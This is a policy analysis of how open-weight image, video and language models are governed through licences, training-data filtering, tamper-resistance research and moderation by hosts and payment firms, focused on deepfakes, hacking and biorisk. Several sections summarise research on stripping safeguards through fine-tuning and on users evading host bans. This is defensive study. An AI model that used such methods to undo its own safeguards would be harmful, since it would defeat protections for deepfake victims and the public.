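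Meta has the best-known enforcement record because Llama was so popular. In 2023 it sent copyright notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of the first Llama model. The notices concerned copying, not harmful use. Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and some recipients disputed its claims.

A clearer breach of a use restriction came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a chatbot for military purposes from an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the researchers' use was unauthorised. Its statement may have embarrassed them, but it could not take the model away from them, and an American lawsuit would have had little effect on a foreign army.

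The website AI-Radar reported that Meta sent a legal notice in May 2026 to a project distributing modified Llama models, and that the project removed them. Such a notice can work without a court ruling if the recipient is easy to find and does not want a legal dispute with a large company, but it does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

Use restrictions are much easier to enforce on closed models, because their developers can cut off access without a lawsuit. OpenAI did this in January 2024, when it suspended the developer of a chatbot for the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But even developers of closed models enforce their terms selectively. Henderson and Lemley found that chatbots readily answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice, although their developers' policies restricted such advice.

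Some developers are among the richest companies in the world, so the cost of litigation does not fully explain why developers hold back from suing. They also have a conflict of interest, because many train their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it. If a court ruled that online terms are strictly enforceable, those websites could use the ruling against the developers. Henderson and Lemley suspect this may be why YouTube has not sued the companies that reportedly collect its videos. The two also think developers are more likely to sue competitors than abusers, because competitors threaten their income. The victims of a deepfake have the strongest reason to enforce the restrictions, but they are not parties to the licence.

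### Licences that a maker could tighten later

Some lawyers think the permanence of ordinary open licences is part of the problem. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WizardLM 2, a language model that Microsoft released under the Apache licence in April 2024. Microsoft deleted it soon afterwards because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not withdraw their permission to use it.

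Gagnon and colleagues propose a "modifiable" version of existing licences, which would let a model's developer add new use restrictions, revoke the licence completely, or require everyone to move to a newer release. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to act in good faith to avoid harm or liability, treat all users alike and give them time to adapt. The developer could not use these powers to punish a critic or start charging for a free model. Suppose a developer publishes a model that analyses how people walk, meant to prevent accidents at work, and later learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use and give everyone 30 days to comply.

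The proposal would solve a problem for makers who discover a danger after release. A company that follows its licences would probably stop using a revoked model, and the maker would no longer be permitting a use it now considers harmful. But every change would have to pass down the same chain in which most terms already get lost, and Gagnon and colleagues admit that changes are unlikely to reach everyone through licence files alone. Revocation also assumes that people need permission to use the weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, a stranger who never agreed to the licence may not need permission.

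The power to revoke a licence would also create risks for honest users. A hospital might spend a year testing a model and then have 30 days to replace it. Scientists could lose the right to rerun an experiment. A revocable licence is easier to justify for a narrow tool with an obvious potential for abuse, such as a method for reproducing a person's likeness, than for a general training library that thousands of projects depend on.

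### The return to permissive licences

While lawyers debated how to strengthen use restrictions, several leading developers began to abandon them. DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss that August, and Google chose it for Gemma 4 in 2026.

Meta's change of course is the most striking because the Llama licence was the most prominent example of restricted release. Llama 4's terms, as recorded in AboutCode's licence database, forbid impersonating people without consent and passing off the model's output as human. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers, under the Apache 2.0 licence (*Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026), which has no such restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses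 of old".

| Developer | Earlier terms | Newer release and its licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Custom licence with forbidden uses | R1, MIT |
| OpenAI | Policies for its closed models | gpt-oss, Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemma terms with a separate use policy | Gemma 4, Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Llama licence with forbidden uses | Muse Glimmer, Apache 2.0 |

Developers who choose a permissive licence can still publish a separate use policy, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but OpenAI's policy is very short and requires little more than compliance with the law. Using gpt-oss for fraud is illegal with or without the policy, so the policy gives victims almost no extra protection.

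The reasons for the change seem mainly commercial. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes Meta's return to open models partly to businesses that want control over the models they use. A permissive licence suits these customers because their lawyers know it well and do not have to interpret a list of banned uses. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for coding, document analysis and personal assistants. A business can start on any of these without checking whether a clause on medical or legal advice applies.

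These changes are unlikely to cause much more misuse by determined abusers, who had little to fear from the old terms. They weaken restraint more among companies, which had more reason to respect those terms. If the largest laboratories no longer attach restrictions, a small team that still attaches them may look eccentric, and the norm that supporters of RAILs hoped to establish becomes harder to sustain.

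All four models produce text, so the change matters more for fraud and cyberattacks than for sexual deepfakes. A developer of image models could still reasonably keep a narrow ban on sexual images of real people.

Companies that offer another developer's model can also add their own restrictions. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through a trial service under its own model agreement, while noting that Meta's base model is under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA can refuse to serve customers who break its terms, a practical power that the licence on a downloaded file doesn't provide. But anyone can avoid those terms by downloading the weights from Meta's Hugging Face page.

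## Do safeguards built in before release survive later modification?

A safeguard built into a model's weights is copied with them, so it affects even people who have never seen the licence. But anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and may undo the safeguard in the process. How hard the safeguard is to undo depends mostly on whether the developer suppressed an unwanted ability or never taught it to the model.

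### Covering up an ability or never teaching it

People who ran the first Stable Diffusion on their own computers could switch off its output filter because it was a separate program that checked each image after the model produced it. Removing the filter did not affect the model. Such filters work better on closed models because the developer runs the filter.

A developer can also train a finished model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. These changes are in the weights, so nobody can simply leave them out, but they tend to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. In the research it reviews, such safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, each step being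 one small adjustment of the weights.

With data filtering, the developer removes harmful material before training, so later modification cannot recover a hidden ability. Someone who wants a filtered image model to draw a naked body has to teach it, which takes pictures, computing time and some skill. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always succeed, so filtering can only make misuse harder.

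### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence on image models comes from a policy change at Stability AI. The company trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion on lightly filtered internet data that included sexual images and child sexual abuse material. For version 2, three months later, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that were fine-tuned from each version, and searched for images using three sexual terms.

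| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First released | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual images in the training data | Yes | Filtered out | Not disclosed |
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary models, implied by the ratio | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| Hits for sexual images | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |

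Much of the drop in sexual models, from 37,075 for version 1 to 186 for version 2, reflects version 2's general unpopularity rather than filtering. Version 1 also had about 81 times as many ordinary models. If version 2's roughly 930 ordinary models had come with sexual ones at version 1's rate, there would have been about 456 sexual models. After adjusting for general unpopularity, the difference is therefore a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 200 in the raw counts.

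The factor of 2.5 may underestimate the effect of filtering, because filtering may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who said the community had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual content. Another complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in sexual images. The counts can't separate these reasons, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design may have mattered too.

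SDXL is weaker evidence than it first appears. Stability AI's report on the model gave no details about sexual images in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had resumed training on them, partly because people used SDXL so heavily for sexual content. That inference is plausible, but it assumes the link between training data and use that the comparison is meant to test.

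A bigger problem is that version 1 was still available when version 2 came out, so people who wanted to make sexual deepfakes could keep using it. The figures show that fewer people used version 2 for sexual content, but not that there was less sexual content overall, let alone less abuse. Filtering a new model protects people mainly when it is much better than the old ones, because abusers then have to accept lower quality or train the new model further. Eight months after version 2, SDXL gave them a better model without that extra training.

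The episode also shows that filtering can put a developer at a disadvantage. If users punish a company for filtering and reward competitors that don't filter, the company has a strong reason to stop. A norm that all developers of image models followed would remove much of that pressure.

### Video models and their licences

Filtering has a mixed record among newer video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x is the most popular base for sexual variants on Civitai, yet Alibaba's technical report says it filtered inappropriate content out of all its training data. The report describes this filtering in only one sentence, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too lenient or whether users easily taught the model what the filter had removed. Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked.

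They also compared the licence terms of ten open-weight video models with how people used the models. For each model, they divided its share of search hits in sexual forums or categories by its share in ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means people used the model disproportionately for sexual content.

| Model | Licence forbids NCII | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio on Civitai and an archive of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
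| Wan 2.x | No | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Yes | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| HunyuanVideo | Yes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | Yes | 0.46 | No data |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | Yes | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| CogVideoX | No | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Mochi 1 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| LTX-Video | No | 0.04 | 2.33 |
| Cosmos | Yes | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| SeedVR2 | No | 0.00 | 0.82 |

The licences don't seem to make any difference. Two sections of Stable Video Diffusion's terms prohibit NCII, but the model accounted for 46% of the hits in Reddit's sexual forums and only 24% in the ordinary ones. Mochi 1 has no such clause, and people rarely used it for sexual content on either site. Together, the five models with a clause had a similar share of the hits in both kinds of Reddit forum, 59% in the sexual ones and 56% in the ordinary ones.

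Ten models are too few to rule out a small effect, and the search hits include explicit videos of invented characters, which clauses against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) don't prohibit. But if these clauses discouraged many people, there would probably be some sign of it among the models that have them.

Reported safeguards don't predict use any better, mainly because developers report so few. None of the ten described unlearning, protection against tampering or a staged release. Only Cosmos's developers published tests for sexual content, though CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some filtering and testing. No developer reported testing its model after fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions are a major source of the abuse.

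A law could give developers a reason to do more. An Arkansas act of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer did not have "reasonable safeguards" against it. A court might then have to decide whether a filter that users can switch off counts as a reasonable safeguard.

### Language models that never read the material

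Researchers have tested data filtering more rigorously on language models, where they can train matched models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

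Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list of technical words. More than 90% of the documents did not contain enough of them to need any further check.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which were about the dangerous subjects and which were ordinary science.

The second stage keeps harmless biology documents that use the same vocabulary. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, so computing power is a weak reason not to filter.

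O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions whose answers are fairly harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with about 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

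O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the safeguard. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes a forbidden subject.

| Attempt to get round the safeguard | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training on harmless text | Held | Soon failed |
| Further training on the removed subject | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
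| Giving the model a text that contains the answer | Failed | Held |
| Training on the subject and supplying the text | Failed | Failed |

The first row also matters for honest users, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could destroy a safeguard by accident. Harmless training could not bring back filtered material, because the model had never learned it.

The second row shows the main result, that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the best earlier safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to do that could continue at little extra cost.

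They think the main obstacle would be getting good training material. The collection they used has about 24,000 documents, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the related tests. Actually dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out as dangerous, since those documents would make it easier to train the removed knowledge back in.

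This obstacle hardly exists for sexual deepfakes. Pictures of naked people are plentiful, and it takes no expertise to recognise one. A filtered image model may therefore be much easier to retrain than a language model filtered for biology.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because behaviours such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts found in only a few documents. Filtering is therefore unlikely to do much to stop someone who wants a chatbot to write abusive messages.

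These were small models, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to compete with others of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge or make better use of documents a user supplied. The results are strong evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that it would be an adequate safeguard for the best models of 2026.

### Training a model to resist tampering

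Some researchers prefer to harden a finished model rather than train a new one on filtered data. A common approach is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model until the simulated attack stops working. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this approach with stronger simulated attacks.

Early attempts to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning were disappointing. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and, in earlier tests, had resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. There has been more progress with image models. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while still letting users train the model on harmless images. If this result holds up, the method would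 suit a base image model well, since artists could still fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

Comparing 2,500 steps in one study with 10,000 in another is risky, because a step can involve more or less data and an attacker who chooses better settings may need far fewer steps. To deal with this problem, *TamperBench* (2026) puts 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. It varies the settings of each attack so that a defence doesn't look strong merely because the attacker chose badly. A model advertised as tamper-resistant should have to pass a shared test of this kind.

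### A coding model with less hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, which it had trained on filtered data. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

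Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed fewer than 10 of the 57 percentage points that it would otherwise have gained over K3.

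The cuts probably had little effect because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Someone who can read a large program, notice a mistake and write code to test it can do much of what an attacker does. Moonshot could not remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers. The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it probably still had whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

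Filtering had one modest success on the same test, where it kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better open model than they already had. Moonshot reports that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score, but the released version did not.

Independent tests are less reassuring. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that British and American government testers found in July that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed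 AISI's hardest range.

AISI did not have to remove any safeguards. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi attempted every task and that each successful attack cost about $42. The missing data made the model somewhat worse at hacking but did not make it refuse tasks. Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that nobody else looks at. That benefit is real, and a model with no hacking skill would provide little of it.

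### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that biologists can use to study genes and mutations. Its developers trained it on DNA sequences instead of text, and left out the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. They hoped this would make the model little help to someone who wanted to make one of these viruses more dangerous.

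*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether the knowledge gap left by filtering would last. The researchers concluded that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and that filtering should not be the only safeguard on this kind of model.

This result is less encouraging than the one for language models, although both projects removed biological data before training. One possible reason is that viruses share much of their biology with other living things, so a model trained on millions of other sequences has already learned some of what applies to viruses. The tests measured what the model could predict on a computer, and they don't show that anyone could use it to make a virus.

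Data filtering thus lasts longest when the removed knowledge is specialised, hard to find elsewhere and separate from what honest users need. Biological text comes closest to meeting these conditions. Hacking knowledge overlaps heavily with the skills programmers need, and sexual images are easy to find elsewhere.

### Does extra effort deter anyone?

Even a lasting safeguard may seem pointless if abusers can use another model. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which is similar to the claim that somebody else would have built the tool anyway. Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion are already on thousands of computers, so it would seem to make no difference if one more developer took care.

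They reply that most people don't look very hard for a way round an obstacle. Their main example is online piracy. One study they cite found that legal sales rose by 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, although anyone determined could still find the copies. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort is most likely to put off people like them.

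At the end of 2025, people discovered that the image editor in xAI's Grok, a closed model, would readily undress people in photographs. One researcher then counted 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour. Open models that could do the same had been available for years, but many of the people who used Grok this way would probably never have installed one.

Piracy is an imperfect comparison, however. People who couldn't find a pirated film could buy it legally, but there is no legal version of a sexual deepfake made without consent. The piracy study also concerned how easily people could find content, which depends more on search engines and hosts than on the developers who train models.

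As with the filter that the open-source deepfake project considered, one person can defeat the safeguard for everyone. Suppose it takes 40 hours to teach a filtered model to make sexual images. If 1,000 people each had to do this, nearly all of them would give up. But if one of them does it and uploads the result, the other 999 only have to download a file. Filtering is therefore much more useful if hosts refuse to distribute the retrained versions.

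The argument that safeguards help by making misuse take more effort is also weaker for cyberattacks. A criminal who expects to steal a million dollars will be willing to spend a week retraining a model, and a government can spend much longer. In biology, the few people who want to cause mass harm are presumably determined, but they may lack the expertise to replace what a filter removed, so the extra effort could still stop some of them.

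Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. In December 2023, researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION released a cleaned version the following August, but people still commonly use models trained on the old one. This is a good reason to filter training data before the first release of a new kind of model, when abusers have no equally good alternative, but a much weaker reason when several unfiltered models are already at least as good.

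### The comparisons that are missing

Researchers could repeat O'Brien and colleagues' text experiment with image models. They would train two models that differ only in whether the training data included sexual images, then measure how much time, money and skill it takes to make the filtered model match the other. They could use lawful pictures of consenting adults and keep both models private. The result would replace the guesswork about Stable Diffusion 2, whose developer changed several things at once.

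Laboratory tests can't measure how many people would make the effort. To find out, investigators would have to record which base model offenders had used, and whether they had retrained it themselves, downloaded a retrained version or paid for an app. If a much better model trained on filtered data came out, and abuse moved to older models without falling, the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument would look right. If total abuse across all models fell instead, that would support Kamachee and colleagues.

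Moonshot could test this fairly easily for hacking, because it has trained Kimi K3.1 Pro both with and without the cyberattack material. It could let a body such as AISI train the released version on the missing material and see how long it took to get from 81% to 90.5%. If that took an afternoon, removing the material would give very little protection against a serious attacker. If it took months and a large budget, other developers would have good reason to remove such material too.

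## Can model hosts and payment firms enforce the norms?

Safeguards do more good if hosts such as Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub refuse to distribute versions without them. Hosts can still control what users download after a tool's release, when its makers no longer can, because users return to the hosts for each new file. Payment firms have power over some hosts, since a site that sells memberships needs someone to process the payments.

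### What a host can do

A host can restrict a file in several ways without the maker's consent or a court order, but none of them affects copies that people already have.

| Measure | Example | Who can get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the file | Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan | Anyone who has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Require a login, contact details or a stated purpose | GitHub put a deepfake program behind a login wall | People who give false details |
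| Attach a warning | Hugging Face asked for disclaimers on GPT-4chan | Anyone who ignores it |
| Delist, or show less often | Civitai made content depicting real people harder to find | People with a direct link |
| Stop running the model on its own computers | Hugging Face asked for GPT-4chan's online demo to be switched off | People who can run it at home |
| Ban the uploader | Any host can close an account | People who open another account |

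Deciding when to use these measures is harder. Gorwa and Veale describe three standards by which a host could judge a model: its intended use, misuse that has already come to light, or what people might do with it. Moderators can often work out the intended use from the title and description. To learn about actual misuse, they would have to follow what happens outside the site. Judging models by possible misuse would put almost every image generator under suspicion. Intended use is therefore the most practical standard, but it depends on uploaders describing their models honestly.

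### GPT-4chan and peer pressure

When Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case. Prominent researchers argued publicly that the model had caused harm or very probably would, and that it was unethical to deploy it on 4chan's users. Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He was still willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people run it without technical skill. The staff eventually blocked access completely.

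The episode also seems to have led to lasting rules. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face published a content policy that August that set no clear standards for models and instead asked users for feedback. In June 2023 the company extended its list of restricted content to models and datasets.

Peer pressure worked here under favourable conditions, since Kilcher was a known member of the field who had publicised the stunt, and Hugging Face depended on researchers' goodwill. But the criticism came after the chatbot had made its 30,000 posts. The block also deprived researchers who study toxic speech of a model they might have used. Someone who uploads sexual adapters under a pseudonym has no professional reputation to protect, so critics can only put pressure on the host.

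### Why hosts hesitate over general-purpose code

Hosts can face trouble for removing a tool as well as for keeping it. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads videos from YouTube. GitHub complied, but users protested, and the company restored youtube-dl after receiving legal advice that the program did not bypass any copy protection. GitHub then set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar demands.

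In early 2021 GitHub drew criticism for removing demonstration code that exploited four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Criminals were already using the flaws, but security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available so that others can study it. Microsoft owns GitHub, which made the removal look self-interested. GitHub first proposed banning code that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting users it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. It still hosts Metasploit, a large collection of attack code that professional security testers rely on.

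In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that made Xi Jinping sing, which many people would regard as satire. The company cited a term in the underlying software's licence that prohibited political uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that equivalent models of Joe Biden were still on the site. A host that can remove any model for breaking any licence can easily enforce its rules selectively.

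These disputes give a host good reason to be slow to remove a training library or a security tool, but not an adapter whose file name contains a real woman's name and the name of a pornographic base model, because such an adapter has no comparable group of honest users.

### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

Civitai was more exposed to commercial pressure than GitHub. It sold memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spent to generate images. It also ran a bounty system that let users post paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated media, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

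In December 2023 OctoML, whose computers generated images for Civitai's users, stopped working with Civitai after press reports that some of the images might amount to child sexual abuse material. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* notes that OctoML had first tried to keep working with Civitai and filter the images. Civitai stayed in operation and continued to host models of real people.

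Payment firms achieved much more in the spring of 2025. In April, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor was still not satisfied, and in May Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from the 23rd (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). On 22 May it banned all models and images of real people, even innocuous ones. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

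Civitai attributed its ban on models of real people to new regulations in the United States and Europe as well as to payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and the Take It Down Act became law that same month. But Civitai had allowed these models for two and a half years, despite repeated press investigations, and banned them within weeks once its income was at risk. In July, Tensor.Art, to which many Civitai users had moved their models, "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities, also under pressure from payment firms, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported.

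Payment firms are effective partly because there are few of them and they can act across borders without proving anything in court. Not having to prove anything also makes them poor judges of what should be banned. Civitai's April rules also banned depictions of hypnosis, and the May ban covered political satire and portraits that people had made of themselves. A payment firm has little reason to protect such uses, since it loses almost nothing by being too strict. Payment firms have much less power over a host that earns its money from large businesses, or over volunteers who share files for free.

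### Where the banned models went

Before the ban, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Of these, 33,804 (15%) were adapters that Civitai had flagged as reproducing a real person. Their later data showed that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models after changing its policy.

Users had begun saving copies before Civitai announced the ban. Hundreds of them organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies dull names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up an original model and find its new link.

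About a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on one site within two months. Most of the deleted models were still harder to find, though volunteers probably saved the most popular ones first. Other copies may have gone to other hosts or stayed on private computers.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibited sexual content created without the explicit consent of the person shown. It did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, so it did not clearly cover an adapter with no sexual label. But some files clearly broke the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a sexual model of an actress, made to look like a teenager, that had been on the site for almost five months by July 2025. The uploader must have posted it before Civitai's ban, so Hugging Face was already hosting such material by then. After Transformer sent it a list of links, Hugging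 Face removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a similar problem on the site, where one user had more than a dozen tools for making sexual deepfakes of prominent people in and around politics. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. Since that investigation, Hugging Face had tightened its terms on child sexual exploitation and terrorism at the urging of eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which can penalise the company for failing to enforce them. Those terms do not cover deepfakes of adults.

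Hugging Face removed files within days when a journalist sent it links, which suggests that it lacked the will or the staff more than the power. It could also catch many copies automatically by checking every upload against a list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Civitai identified each model by its hash, and renaming a file does not change its hash. 404 Media used Wagner and Cetinic's list of hashes and names to track down the disguised copies. An uploader could defeat the check by altering the file slightly, but the volunteers' own index also relied on hashes, so they would have had to rebuild it.

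### What 29,000 suspicious names prove

In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that people often use as coded labels for abusive sexual models. They found over 29,000 models, concentrated particularly on Civitai.

A name is weak evidence of what any one of these models is for. One of the search terms was "realistic", which could equally describe a model that generates images of invented adults. Kamachee and colleagues limited the Civitai search to generators of sexual content, but much of that content is lawful, and they accept that a single term does not show a model's purpose. The search also misses abusive models with harmless names, such as the disguised copies on Hugging Face. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 29,000.

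The figure is even weaker evidence about the effect of Civitai's ban. It comes from a single search a year after the ban, with no earlier search to compare it with. The ban also concerned models of real people, whereas most of the search terms refer to youth, undressing or realism.

### Apps that run on the host's computers

Hosts have much more control when they run a model themselves. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", small apps that anyone can use in a browser. Someone who uses one to undress a woman in a photograph does not need to download anything, and the request passes through Hugging Face's systems, much as a request to a closed model passes through its provider's systems.

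Hugging Face has made little use of this control. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They had a language model read the code of the apps that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked their output and none checked the user's request. They also asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

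Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted from these apps. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and every user received an error message instead of a picture. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
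| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests, so banning celebrity models would hardly have affected this kind of abuse. The researchers regard 73% as a lower bound, because openly sexual apps would attract more such requests. But the error message may have pushed the figure up, since a user who saw it could reword the request several times and each version would count. Some of the people in the pictures may also have been AI-generated. Even allowing generously for these problems, sexual misuse was clearly common.

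The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter in which Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face for an explanation, noting that the company had reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true of 1.5 million Spaces with different designs, but the company could instead test each Space before listing it and again when the owner changes it. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype, built within about a week of the report, that automatically found Spaces capable of producing these images.

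### Did the ban reduce abuse or move it?

Displacement occurs when restricting one tool or site moves misuse to another. Counts of models on Civitai cannot measure it, because they would fall by the same amount whether users gave up or went elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues provide a good baseline for downloadable deepfake models before the ban, but there seems to be no comparable measure of total abuse that covers the months before and after it.

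The closest evidence is *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about making sexual deepfakes. Mentions of tools and places to get them rose briefly in July and August 2025, a couple of months after Civitai's ban. Users mentioned file-sharing services more than twice as often as model hosts. Medeiros and colleagues think some sharing may have moved to 4chan.

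This is plausible, but their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they don't show how common such posts were beforehand. Tensor.Art's restrictions in July could also explain the rise. Since the increase did not last, it may reflect people looking for lost files more than a permanent move.

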